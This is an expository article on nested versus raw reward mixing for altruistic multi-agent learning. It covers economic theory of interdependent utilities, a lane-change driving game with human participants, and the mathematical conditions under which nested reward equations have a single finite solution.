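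For all the linear forms, agent 1's ratio is its weight on u_2 times the weight agent 2 keeps on its own raw reward, divided by the weight agent 1 keeps on its own. With the projection formula for social value orientation, the ratio is tan θ_1 · cos θ_2. Two nested agents have a ratio of about 0.71 if both are at 45 degrees, and 0.5 if both have α = 0.5. Under raw mixing, both settings give a ratio of 1, so the conversion table for raw mixing does not apply to nested mixing.

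Simon and colleagues illustrate the convex form with a couple choosing a restaurant. The food's spiciness x runs from 0 to 1. Person 1 likes spice and gets a value of √x, while person 2 dislikes it and gets 1 − x. Person 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on their own value and 0.8 on their partner's overall satisfaction, and person 2 puts 0.5 on each. Since each person's satisfaction depends on the other's, solving for both gives person 1 effective weights of 1/3 on their own value and 2/3 on their partner's, and gives person 2 weights of 5/6 and 1/6. Person 1 therefore prefers a spiciness of about 0.06, and person 2 prefers 0.01.

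Using the same numbers as raw weights lowers person 1's favourite spice level to about 0.016 and raises person 2's to 0.25. Person 2 then wants much hotter food than person 1, even though person 2 dislikes spice and person 1 likes it.

One might expect endless mutual care to make two agents want the same thing. Simon and colleagues show that it doesn't. In the convex form, the gap between the two shaped rewards is

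u_1 − u_2 = (r_1 − r_2)·(1−α_1)·(1−α_2)/(1 − α_1·α_2).

Weighting the other agent's shaped reward narrows the gap between the two agents' rewards, but closes it only if the raw rewards are equal or one agent ignores its own reward. With both weights at 0.5, the raw gap of 4 in the Clean Up example shrinks to 1.33. Mixing raw rewards at 0.5 would instead give both agents a reward of 4, leaving no gap.

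### The prisoner's dilemma with nested care

When both agents have the same convex weight α, the ratio is α, whereas under raw mixing it is α/(1−α), which is always larger. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation is the best reply whatever the other agent does once the ratio reaches 2/3. This requires α ≥ 2/3 for nested agents but only α ≥ 0.4 for raw mixers. Nested agents always defect when α is below 1/4, and raw mixers do so when it is below 0.2.

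A designer who picks α = 0.5 gets very different agents from the two designs. The table shows what agent 1 trains on.

| Outcome | Raw mixing, α = 0.5 | Nested mixing, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

The raw mixer does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The nested agent does better by defecting on a cooperator (3.33 against 3) and by cooperating with a defector (1.67 against 1), so mutual cooperation isn't stable, as with additive raw mixers at a = 0.5.

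A nested agent cooperates whatever its partner does if α_1 ≥ 2/(5 − 3·α_2), so the weight it needs rises with its partner's weight. The threshold is 0.4 against a selfish partner, 0.57 against a partner with α_2 = 0.5, and 0.87 against one with α_2 = 0.9. An agent with α_1 = 0.5 therefore always cooperates with a selfish partner, which will exploit it, but would defect against a cooperating partner with the same weight as its own.

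Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, noticed the same thing in another prisoner's dilemma, where both players get 0 if they cooperate and −6 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator −9. Two players who each weigh their own payoff and the other's final utility equally will both cooperate. Yet a player needs less altruism to cooperate with a selfish partner than with an altruistic one (a convex weight of 0.25 against 0.4, by the formula above). Jamison explains that defection hurts an altruist less because the defector's gain partly offsets its own loss. Defecting on a selfish cooperator lowers that player's final utility by 9, but defecting on a half-altruistic one lowers it by only 5.

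Half-altruists cooperate in Jamison's game and not in the one above because a cooperator in Jamison's game gives up less relative to what the other player gains. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 9, whatever the other does, so a ratio of 1/3 is enough.

Jamison also pairs a half-altruist with a spiteful player, who keeps a third of its own payoff and subtracts two thirds of the other's final utility. The half-altruist is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Under the rule for ratios, the spiteful player's weight of 1/3 on its own payoff gives the half-altruist a ratio of 1/3, which is the threshold. A generous partner that kept a third and *added* two thirds would produce the same ratio. With two agents, the partner's weight on agent 1's utility only adds a multiple of agent 1's own shaped reward, which changes the scale of that reward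 but not the ratio. A nested agent is therefore just as kind to a partner that wishes it harm as to one that wishes it well, so long as both partners keep the same weight on their own reward.

Some designs don't work the circle all the way through. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021) defines an agent's reward from its estimate of the other agent's reward, which may have a social part of its own, and stops at a maximum level that the designer sets. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the single-agent version of a Markov game.)

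The number of rounds can change how agents behave. Suppose both agents have α = 0.5, start from raw rewards and recompute at the same time. Their ratio is 1 after one round, which is the same as mixing raw rewards. It is 0.33 after two rounds, 0.6 after three and 0.45 after four, converging to 0.5 from alternating sides. In the prisoner's dilemma above, agents that stop after one round always cooperate, while agents that run more rounds would defect against a cooperator.

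### Any number of agents

For larger groups, it is easier to write the equations all at once. Let r and u be the lists of raw and shaped rewards. The weight matrix A is a table whose entry a_ij is the weight agent i puts on agent j's shaped reward, with zeros on the diagonal. A second table, D, has the weight each agent keeps on its own raw reward along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the additive form those weights are all 1, and in the convex form they are 1−α_i. Then

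u = D·r + A·u, which gives u = (I − A)⁻¹·D·r.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, and the exponent −1 means a matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing. Row i of (I − A)⁻¹·D contains agent i's effective weights.

When the rounds of care die out, the inverse is also an infinite sum:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

Each term covers routes of care one step longer than the term before. The entry of A² for agents 1 and 3 multiplies the weights along each two-step route from 1 to 3, then adds the products. A³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. With two agents, the only way back to agent 1 is through agent 2, and each round trip multiplies the weight by a_1·a_2. The sum 1 + a_1·a_2 + (a_1·a_2)² + … equals 1/(1 − a_1·a_2), the multiplier found earlier.

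The diagonal of A has to stay at zero because an agent's raw reward could otherwise drop out of its shaped reward. A programmer might average the agent's own shaped reward, instead of its raw reward, with its partner's shaped reward. Jamison points out that if u_1 = 0.5·u_1 + 0.5·u_2, then u_1 = u_2, which no longer includes agent 1's raw reward. With a selfish partner, agent 1 would train on r_2 alone.

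*Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) uses the matrix solution to choose one option for a group, such as a restaurant for a family. The paper calls raw mixing "local" empathy and nested mixing "global" empathy. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) builds on both to infer which experts on an emergency panel consider one another's preferences.

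In an example from Salehi-Abari and colleagues, four people rank three options, and each gets 2 for their favourite, 1 for their second choice and 0 for their last. Without empathy, option a has the highest total. With one set of empathy weights, option b is best for the group under raw mixing, but option c is best under nested mixing.

Only person 4 ranks c first. If nobody cared about anyone else, person 4's preferences would get 25 per cent of the weight in the group's total. Raw mixing raises that to 35 per cent, because others care about person 4, and nesting raises it to 59 per cent. The example is artificial, but it shows that in a group of four, unlike in an additive pair, the two designs can lead to different best outcomes with the same weights.

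### Inherited care and inherited hostility

The simplest network where nesting adds something new is a chain. Agent 1 cares about agent 2 with weight a, agent 2 cares about agent 3 with weight b, and agent 3 is selfish. Starting from the far end,

u_3 = r_3, u_2 = r_2 + b·r_3, and u_1 = r_1 + a·r_2 + ab·r_3.

Agent 1 now cares about agent 3 with weight ab, although its designer gave agent 3 no weight. If a and b are both 0.5, the inherited weight is 0.25. Simon and colleagues remark that, surprisingly, in groups larger than two a person's satisfaction can depend on someone they never deal with.

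In the convex form, agent 1 can weight agent 3's raw reward more heavily than agent 2's, even though it counts agent 3's only through agent 2's shaped reward. Agent 1's effective weights are 1−α_1 on its own raw reward, α_1·(1−α_2) on agent 2's and α_1·α_2 on agent 3's. When α_1 and α_2 are both 0.5, agent 1 weights agent 2's and agent 3's raw rewards equally. If α_2 rises to 0.8, the weights become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and agent 1 will give up 3 units of agent 2's reward to get 1 for agent 3. This might surprise a designer who only wanted agent 1 to look after agent 2, but it matches what agent 2 is trained to pursue.

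If agent 2 is hostile to agent 3, b is negative. Then ab is also negative, and agent 1 becomes hostile to agent 3 too, as it did when it inferred a hostile partner's reward. Giving agent 1 a positive direct weight on agent 3's reward can cancel this out. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a direct weight of 0.25 makes agent 1 neutral toward agent 3. But the right direct weight depends on b. If b falls to −1, the same direct weight leaves agent 1 with a total weight of −0.25 on agent 3's reward.

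Two negative weights multiply to a positive one, so if agent 1 is hostile to agent 2 and agent 2 is hostile to agent 3, agent 1 comes to favour agent 3.

Agents can also come to care about each other through something that isn't an agent. In another example from Simon and colleagues, eight volunteers each put a weight of 0.75 on their own satisfaction and 0.25 on the success of their group. The group's success in turn puts a weight of 0.6 on how well its activity goes and 0.05 on each volunteer's overall satisfaction. No volunteer cares directly about any other, but solving the equations gives each of them a small weight on every other's satisfaction, about 1/73 of the weight on their own. The weight on the activity is much larger, at 1/6, which is enough to make everyone prefer that each volunteer spend about an hour a week on promotion. Selfish volunteers would prefer to spend none.

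### Equivalence with raw mixing

Whatever the network looks like, solving the equations gives each agent a fixed weight on each raw reward. Every linear nested design whose rounds of care shrink to zero is therefore equivalent to some raw mix, which a designer could have specified directly. In a Markov game, the designer can compute these effective weights once and apply them at every time step, so agents don't need to exchange shaped rewards during training.

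Economists have studied this equivalence more generally. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when a set of utilities that depend on one another produces a unique set of preferences over who gets what, and which different sets produce the same preferences. The equivalence can also hold for nonlinear formulas, though the result is then no longer a weighted sum. Simon and colleagues change the restaurant example so that person 2's satisfaction is their own value multiplied by person 1's satisfaction. Solving for person 1's satisfaction gives 0.2·v_1/(1 − 0.8·v_2), where v_1 and v_2 are the two people's own values. This formula still uses only their own values, but how much v_2 matters now depends on the outcome.

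An observer who watches a fixed group with fixed weights can't show that its members are nested mixers, because raw mixers with the right weights would act in the same way. (During training, the larger scale of additive nested rewards might still make a difference. At a = 0.9, the multiplier is about 5.3.)

But some raw mixes have no nested counterpart. With two agents in the additive form, nested mixing requires a_1·a_2 < 1, so unlike raw mixing, it can't make both agents weight the other's raw reward above their own. It can approach equal sharing, where each agent weights both rewards equally, but can't reach it.

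In *Altruism in Networks*, Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016) found a further restriction in larger groups. In their model, people in a network can give money to poorer friends and may care about others' private utility, their full utility or both. If people care only about full utilities, and no weight is negative, they always care about their friends' friends. For example, if Ann's ratio towards Bob is 0.5 and Bob's ratio towards Carol is 0.5, Ann's ratio towards Carol must be at least 0.25. Nested care of this kind therefore cannot produce a raw mix in which agent 1 cares about agent 2 and agent 2 cares about agent 3, but agent 1 is indifferent to agent 3.

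This restriction can affect behaviour. When people don't care about their friends' friends, money may have to pass through an intermediary to get from a rich person to a poor one. Under purely nested care it never has to, because the rich person cares enough about the poor one to give directly. Bourlès and colleagues conclude that finding such intermediaries in real data is evidence against purely nested care if the pattern of gifts has only one equilibrium. So behaviour in a fixed group can sometimes rule out nested mixing with positive weights, but it can't rule out raw mixing.

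### When the two designs come apart

The equivalence holds for one group with one set of weights. If either changes, a nested agent's effective weights can change too, while a raw mixer's stay the same.

Suppose every agent adds every other agent's shaped reward to its own with a weight of 0.3. In a group of two, each has a ratio of 0.3 towards the other. This ratio rises to 0.43 when a third agent joins and 0.75 when a fourth does, because each agent now counts the other's reward both directly and through the newcomers' shaped rewards. Suppose two members play the prisoner's dilemma above while the others' raw rewards stay the same. As a pair, they would defect on a cooperator, but in the group of four they always cooperate, even though their weights haven't changed. A raw mixer with a weight of 0.3 would treat its partner the same way in all three groups.

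Averaging in the convex form has a milder effect. Suppose α is 0.5 and each agent mixes in the average of the others' shaped rewards. In a pair, the partner's raw reward has half the weight of the agent's own. In a group of seven, the six others' raw rewards together have 0.86 times the weight of the agent's own, close to the ratio of 1 under raw mixing. Using shaped rewards instead of raw ones makes less difference in the larger group because less of the weight an agent gives the others returns to its own raw reward through their shaped rewards.

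A change in one agent's weights can affect the others in the same way. If agent 2 in the additive chain goes from liking agent 3 to disliking it, agent 1 does too, but a raw mixer in agent 1's place would not. The exception is an additive pair, where agent 2 can care more or less about agent 1 without affecting agent 1's choices.

This also matters for inferring altruism from behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis' method assumes that each agent keeps the same altruism level from group to group. A nested agent would break that assumption, because how altruistic it is in effect can depend on the other agents in its group.

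Even in an additive pair, the two designs differ if an agent can choose its partner. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 0.5 and, whichever partner it picks, the raw rewards are 2 for itself and 6 for the partner. With raw mixing, its shaped reward is 5 either way. With nested mixing, its shaped reward is 5 with a selfish partner and 6.7 with a partner that also has a weight of 0.5, so it prefers the caring partner. If the raw rewards were −2 and −6 instead, the caring partner would increase the nested agent's loss from 5 to 6.7, so the agent would prefer the selfish partner.

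## A test case in driving: two cars that may both yield or both go

Geary and colleagues applied nested mixing to a lane change, first in theory and simulation and then with human drivers. Their method, augmented altruism, uses the convex form.

### The lane-change game

Car 1 is in the left lane, approaching a stopped fire truck, and has to move into the right lane, where car 2 is driving alongside. Car 1 can merge ahead of car 2 or behind it. Car 2 can keep its speed or slow down to make room.

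| | Car 2 yields | Car 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 merges ahead | 1, 0 | −∞, −∞ |
| Car 1 merges behind | −∞, −∞ | 0, 1 |

Each car does better going first than second, but either order is far better than both going, which causes a crash, or both yielding, which leaves them stuck. The game gives both failures a reward of negative infinity.

Many driving planners treat such situations as a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other follows. The leader picks the action that is best for it, given that the follower will choose its own best response. If car 1 leads, it merges ahead and car 2 yields. If car 2 leads, it continues and car 1 merges behind. But two cars that can't communicate have no way to agree on who leads. Geary and colleagues say that a game is in conflict when disagreement about the leader leaves the cars aiming for different outcomes. Some planners still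 avoid this problem by assuming that the leader is already known. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, the controller takes as an input which car is the leader.

To measure the effect of conflict, Geary and colleagues simulated two cars that started roughly side by side at 15 metres per second. Each car planned a route for both cars and assumed the other would follow its part of the plan. When the cars agreed on who would go first, they finished in an average of 4.9 seconds if car 1 merged behind and 6.3 seconds if it merged ahead. The average was 9.9 seconds when both tried to go first and 10 seconds, the score for a failed run, when both yielded.

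### The area of conflict

Giving weight to the other car's reward can resolve a conflict by changing which order a car prefers. Under raw convex mixing, car 1's reward is 1 − α_1 if it goes first and α_1 if car 2 does. Car 1 therefore prefers to let car 2 go first when α_1 is above 0.5, and car 2 prefers to let car 1 go first when α_2 is above 0.5. The cars agree on the order if one weight is above 0.5 and the other is below. If both weights are below 0.5, both cars try to go first, and if both are above, both try to yield.

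The area of conflict is the share of possible pairs of weights, each between 0 and 1, at which the cars clash. It equals the probability that two cars clash if their weights are drawn independently and uniformly from that range. Geary and colleagues calculate an area of 0.5 for raw convex mixing, 0.5 for social value orientation (with angles from 0 to 90 degrees) and 0.386 for nested mixing.

Geary and Gouk checked the calculation in a simulation. They gave each car one of five weights and ran each of the 25 combinations 25 times, with slightly different starting positions. Raw mixing and social value orientation each produced conflict in 13 of the 25 combinations, and nested mixing did so in 9.

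### Collisions and deadlocks

Neither paper reports how much of the area of conflict comes from both cars going and how much from both yielding, but the split can be calculated by assuming that each car acts as leader and pursues the order it prefers. Under raw mixing, both weights are below 0.5 in a quarter of all pairs and above 0.5 in another quarter, so the two failures are equally common.

A nested car prefers to yield when its effective weight on the other car's raw reward exceeds its effective weight on its own. The ratio of these weights is α_1·(1−α_2)/(1−α_1) for car 1 and α_2·(1−α_1)/(1−α_2) for car 2. Both cars yield only if both ratios exceed 1, which would make their product exceed 1. But the product is α_1·α_2, which can't exceed 1, so two nested cars never both yield.

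Car 1 yields when α_1 is above 1/(2−α_2). Averaged over α_2, this happens in 1 − ln 2, or about 30.7 per cent, of pairs of α_1 and α_2. Car 2 yields equally often. In the remaining 38.6 per cent, both cars go, and these are the only pairs in which the cars conflict.

| Method | Both go | Both yield | Area of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No care for the other car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw mixing, convex form or SVO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
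| Nested mixing, convex form | 0.386 | 0 | 0.386 |

The same calculation reproduces Geary and Gouk's totals for weights of 0, 0.25, 0.51, 0.75 and 0.99. Under raw mixing, both cars yield in nine combinations of weights and both go in four. Under nested mixing, nine combinations conflict, and both cars go in all of them, including the one where both weights are 0.99.

Nesting therefore eliminates the cases where both cars yield, but makes it more common for both to go. With the areas in the table, nested mixing has the lower expected harm only if a collision is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a standstill, and most people would consider it far worse than that. The published scores don't reflect this trade-off because they penalise both failures equally. In Geary and Gouk's simulation, each car receives a penalty of 1 for either failure.

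The two failures swap if each car assumes that the other leads. Each car then follows the order it thinks the other prefers, so two cars that both want to go first will both yield. Nested mixing would then produce only deadlocks. However, *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2021) notes that two cars running its planner would each assume that they lead.

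A fleet of identical cars would do much worse than the area of conflict suggests. If two cars have the same weight and the same amount at stake, the formula treats them identically, so they always make the same choice. Two raw mixers with equal weights both go if the weight is below 0.5 and both yield if it is above 0.5. Two nested cars with equal weights both go, whatever the weight. A traffic rule that the merging car must yield would prevent all these clashes, because it decides which car yields regardless of how altruistic the cars are.

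Unequal stakes change the size of the area of conflict but don't bring back the deadlock. If car 1 gains three times as much from going first as car 2 does, the area is 0.375 for raw convex mixing and 0.325 for nested mixing. Both cars going accounts for half of the area under raw convex mixing and all of it under nested mixing. Geary and colleagues find that nested mixing has the smallest area of the methods they compare as long as neither car's stake is more than about three times the other's.

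The comparison also depends on which weights a designer allows. The additive form has an area of conflict of 1 in this game because Geary and colleagues cap its weight a at 1, so neither car gives the other's reward more weight than its own. If a could range from 0 to 2, the area would be 0.5, the same as for the convex form.

### What the human drivers did

Geary and colleagues then tested whether people drive as these models assume. Eleven participants drove a simulated car with a keyboard and produced more than 1,400 trajectories. In some runs they changed lanes, and in others they kept to their lane while an autonomous car tried to merge. Before each run, the researchers told participants to drive either "as if in a rush" or "considerately". The autonomous car followed a fixed set of rules, either aggressive or passive, and they didn't know which.

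Considerate participants consistently let the autonomous car go first. Participants in a rush got ahead of the passive car and crashed into the aggressive one. Geary and colleagues conclude that models with altruism describe human drivers better than a standard Stackelberg game does. But the participants were following instructions, so this is weak evidence of how much drivers care about each other without being asked to. The experiment also provides no evidence on deadlock, the one failure that nesting removes. A deadlock couldn't occur because the autonomous car changed its behaviour only if the participant was ahead of it.

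The last part of the study tested nested care. The researchers told each participant that they had trained a model on that person's driving and could make it more or less aggressive. Each participant then made four lane changes. Before each one, the researchers described the other car as more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than the participant had been. In fact, the other car used the same passive rules every time. Participants consistently merged behind the car when they expected it to be more aggressive than they were, and ahead of it when they expected it to be less aggressive.

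Geary and colleagues argue that raw mixing can't explain this result. A raw mixer weights the two raw rewards according to its own altruism alone, so they expected information about the other car to make no difference. Because it did make a difference, they conclude that drivers take both altruism levels into account, as nested agents do.

The direction of the effect does fit nested care. A nested driver with α_1 = 0.6 weights a selfish car's reward 1.5 times as heavily as its own, so it lets that car go first. If the other car instead gives the driver a weight of 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the driver goes first.

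### Why a selfish driver would react in the same way

The inference fails because a driver's best action depends on what the other car is about to do as well as on the driver's own preferences. In the lane-change game, even a wholly selfish driver should merge behind a car it expects to continue, since merging ahead would cause a crash, and ahead of a car it expects to yield. A participant who hears that the other car is aggressive will expect it to continue. Raw mixers and selfish drivers would therefore both act differently, although their rewards stay the same.

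*Active Altruism Learning*, a later paper by the same researchers, returns to raw mixing and gives the planning car no concern for others. This car doesn't know how altruistic the other car is and has to find out, for instance by nudging towards the lane and watching the response. In one version of the game, merging ahead is worth 3 if the other car makes room and −10 if it doesn't, while merging behind a car that continues is worth 1. The planning car therefore does better by merging ahead only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that the other car will make room.

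In another version, the planner allows that the other car may also think it is the leader. It then gives way if the other car seems selfish enough to insist on going first, and otherwise merges ahead. The participants showed this same pattern, and the planner produces it with α = 0.

Nested preferences produce the same pattern only with an extra assumption. With equal stakes, a nested driver whose weight is below 0.5 prefers to go first however selfish the other car is. For nested care alone to explain why participants consistently merged behind an aggressive car, all of them would have to weight that car's shaped reward above their own raw reward. A simpler explanation is that they merged behind it to avoid a crash.

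Participants may also have taken aggressiveness as a sign of urgency. The researchers had told them earlier that the autonomous car had its own instruction, and one of the participants' instructions was to drive as if in a rush. A raw mixer that believes the other car loses more by waiting has a reason to let it go first, without considering how much weight that car gives to others' rewards.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

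A better test would let the participant decide who goes first and require the other driver to comply, which removes the risk of a clash. The researchers would state how bad each second of delay is for each driver, so that aggressiveness is no longer a sign of urgency. They would then vary only how much the other driver cares about the participant and measure how many seconds of delay the participant accepts to save the other driver one second.

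| Participant | Other driver selfish | Other driver has α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Raw mixer, α = 0.6 | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Nested mixer, α = 0.6 | 1.5 seconds | 0.75 seconds |

Measuring an exchange rate also avoids the problem that a driver with a weight below 0.5 always goes first when the stakes are equal. At α = 0.4, for example, a nested participant would accept a delay of 0.67 seconds to save a selfish driver one second, but only 0.33 seconds to do the same for the other driver.

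People might instead accept more delay for a caring driver than for a selfish one. Such reciprocity would push the result in the opposite direction from nested care. The other driver should be a person, since it is unclear what an autonomous car could lose. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* used a suitable set-up, in which 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a coordination game.

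### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test or tried augmented altruism in a new setting. Newer research on driving does support the simpler explanation, that people respond to what they expect the other car to do. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the others, and a difference remained when the researchers matched the speeds. They suggest two explanations, neither of which requires the driver to care about the other car: some drivers exploit a car that they know will make room, while others correctly judge that its reliable braking lowers the risk.

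Experience has a similar effect. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), an autonomous car tried to get people to slow down. Online participants passed it more often as they became familiar with its behaviour, though the increase at a roundabout was not statistically significant.

Drivers don't all react the same way, however. In the simulator study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), 5 of 13 participants said they took the initiative when other cars' behaviour changed, and 7 said they became more conservative.

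It is also unclear how often real lane changes resemble Geary and colleagues' game. The closest standard game is chicken, where neither player wants to give way. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, estimated rewards for 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo cars. They found a social dilemma in about 4 per cent of cases for the driver changing lanes and 11 per cent for the driver behind, and rarely found chicken. But the data include only lane changes that took place, which excludes cases where each driver waited for the other until the chance had gone.

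## When nested care has one finite answer

In the driving model, the cars' shaped rewards have definite values unless both cars ignore their own rewards completely. Other nested designs fail much more easily. Adding one agent to a group that worked, or raising a weight slightly, can leave the reward equations with no solution, several solutions, or a single solution that trains every agent to avoid reward.

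### Three ways to fail

*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) collects an example of each failure from earlier work in economics. In each example, two agents use the same formula.

Suppose the raw rewards and weights in the additive form are all 1, so that u_1 = 1 + u_2 and u_2 = 1 + u_1. Each agent's shaped reward would have to be 1 more than the other's, so no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. If the agents recompute their rewards in rounds, both rewards rise by 1 every round and never settle. The example comes from the economist David Pearce, who in 1983 studied how people plan over time when they care about one another's happiness.

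Suppose u_1 = √u_2 and u_2 = √u_1. Both rewards could be 0, or both could be 1. The example comes from *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* (Vasquez and Weretka, 2020), a study of emotional contagion. Ray and Vohra interpret it as two people who love each other and could be happy together or unhappy together. Having two solutions may be realistic for people, but a learning algorithm needs a single value for each reward. Recomputing the rewards in rounds nearly always leads to the higher solution. If both start at 0.01, they go to 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56 on their way to 1, and they stay at 0 only if they start there. Linear equations never have exactly two solutions, so this problem arises only with nonlinear formulas.

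The last example has one solution, but an absurd one. Let u_1 = r_1 + 2·u_2 and u_2 = r_2 + 2·u_1. Solving gives

u_1 = −(r_1 + 2·r_2)/3,

and the same for agent 2 with the numbers swapped. In the Clean Up example, raw rewards of 2 and 6 become shaped rewards of −4.7 and −3.3. The designer wanted two agents that like apples and care about each other, but these agents would learn to avoid apples and to keep each other from eating them.

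Pearce explained why this solution should be rejected. If r_1 falls by 1, u_1 should first fall by 1, which lowers u_2 by 2, which lowers u_1 by another 4, and so on without end. But in the formula, u_1 rises by 1/3. This failure is easy to miss because a standard equation solver returns the solution without a warning.

The reversal comes from the denominator 1 − a_1·a_2 in the additive solution, which turns negative once the product of the weights exceeds 1. *Interdependent Utility Functions in an Intergenerational Context* (Shinotsuka, 2001) shows the same reversal in a model of successive generations. One large weight doesn't cause the reversal if the other is small enough. For example, a_1 = 2 and a_2 = 0.25 multiply to 0.5 and give u_1 = 2·r_1 + 4·r_2, where both coefficients are positive, as intended.

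### Conditions for a sensible answer

For linear formulas without negative weights, the most direct test is the spectral radius of the weight matrix. One round of care turns a small change in everyone's shaped rewards into a new change. For certain patterns of change, it multiplies the whole pattern by a number, called an eigenvalue. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of these eigenvalues. If it is below 1, repeated rounds shrink every change toward zero, and the equations have one finite solution, in which no effective weight is negative. For an additive pair, the spectral radius is √(a_1·a_2).

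*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains the spectral radius through cycles, the routes through a network that return to where they began. Each closed route has a product of the weights along it, and the spectral radius measures how quickly the sum of these products over all closed routes of a given length grows or shrinks as that length increases. A chain of agents has a spectral radius of 0 however strongly each cares about the next, because no agent's reward comes back to it. A single cycle whose weights multiply to more than 1 raises the radius above 1. Removing one well-placed agent can bring it back below 1, even if that agent's links are weaker than the others'.

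Bergstrom uses a condition called a dominant diagonal. In its simplest version, each agent's weights on the others must add up to less than 1, so each round of care shrinks the largest change. This version is too strict because it rules out the harmless weights of 2 and 0.25. The full condition, as Shinotsuka states it, lets the designer first choose a new unit for each agent's reward. If agent 1's unit becomes three times as large, the weights of 2 and 0.25 become 0.67 and 0.75, both below 1. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, write that for two agents the condition requires both weights to be below 1. But their own definition allows the change of units, so only the product of the weights has to be below 1.

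Pearce relied on the Hawkins–Simon condition, which economists first used for industries that consume one another's products. An economy can't work if making a tonne of steel, including the coal and machinery involved, uses up more than a tonne of steel. Similarly, a unit of shaped reward must not produce more than a unit of itself after passing through everyone else. To check this, the designer computes the determinant of each top-left square block of the matrix I − A, from the single top-left entry up to the whole matrix. All of them must be positive. For an additive pair this means 1 − a_1·a_2 > 0. For three agents that all give one another the same weight c, it means c < 0.5.

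In a finite group without negative weights, these three conditions are equivalent, so a designer can check whichever is easiest.

Much of this theory concerns families. In 1989, Hori and Kanaya studied generations that care about both their children and their parents, and Bergstrom extended the dominant-diagonal condition to an infinite line of such generations, where it is stricter. Suppose each generation gives its children's shaped reward a weight of 0.9 and its parents' a weight of 0.2. For any finite number of generations, the spectral radius is below 0.85, so there is one finite answer. But the answer grows with the length of the line. With 20 generations and raw rewards of 1, the first generation's shaped reward is about 173, and each further generation raises it by about 18 per cent, so an endless line has no finite total. A long row of learning agents would have a milder version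 of this problem, with a shaped reward that is finite but far too large to train on.

Nonlinear formulas need a different test, because the effect of one agent's reward on another's can vary with the size of the reward. The usual test is whether a round of care is a contraction. This means there is a fixed fraction δ below 1 such that, if the others' shaped rewards change by some amount, each agent's recomputed reward changes by at most δ times that amount. Any two starting guesses then move closer together every round, so all of them end at the same answer. The square-root example fails this test because the square root's slope exceeds 1 for rewards below 0.25.

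The same fraction has to work everywhere. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which each agent's reward always responds less than one for one to the other's, and yet there is no solution. When both agents take a certain action, the formula for positive rewards is

u_1 = u_2 + e^(−u_2), with the same for agent 2.

The slope is below 1 but approaches 1 as rewards grow. Each reward must again be larger than the other, if only slightly. Starting from 0, the recomputed rewards reach about 6.9 after a thousand rounds and 13.8 after a million, and they never stop rising. A designer who plotted only the first few thousand rounds might well conclude the rewards had converged.

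Clipping rewards to a fixed range, a common precaution in reinforcement learning, prevents infinite rewards but can create several answers. For example, if u_1 = 1 + 2·u_2 and u_2 = 1 + 2·u_1, and both are clipped to between −10 and 10, the rewards can both be −10, both −1 or both 10. Repeatedly recomputing them from any positive raw rewards brings both to 10, whether the agents have eaten one apple or six, so the shaped reward gives them almost no information about what they did.

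### What hostile weights change

With two agents, hostility matters through the sign of the product a_1·a_2.

| Weights | Product | Solution for u_1 | Do repeated rounds reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33·r_1 + 0.67·r_2 | Yes |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33·r_1 − 0.67·r_2 | Yes |
| 2 and −2 | −4 | 0.2·r_1 + 0.4·r_2 | No |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.33·r_1 − 0.67·r_2 | No |
| −2 and −2 | 4 | −0.33·r_1 + 0.67·r_2 | No |

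Mild mutual hostility amplifies rewards just as mild mutual care does, because each agent enjoys the other's displeasure at its success. If one agent is friendly and the other hostile, the product of their weights is negative, so the denominator is above 1 and the equations always have one solution with the intended signs. Heifetz and colleagues point out that repeated rounds may not reach it. With weights of 2 and −2, every two rounds multiply an error by −4, so the rewards swing more and more widely around the solution. Solving the equations directly is safer in that case.

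The last row is Ray and Vohra's example of unstable hate, which they credit to Bergstrom. Hatfield and McCoy enjoy whiskey and hate each other intensely. The designer intended them to be spiteful, but in the solution each is worse off for drinking and better off when the other drinks, so they sacrifice their own interests for each other. Both abstain and get 0, although both would get a third if each drank one unit.

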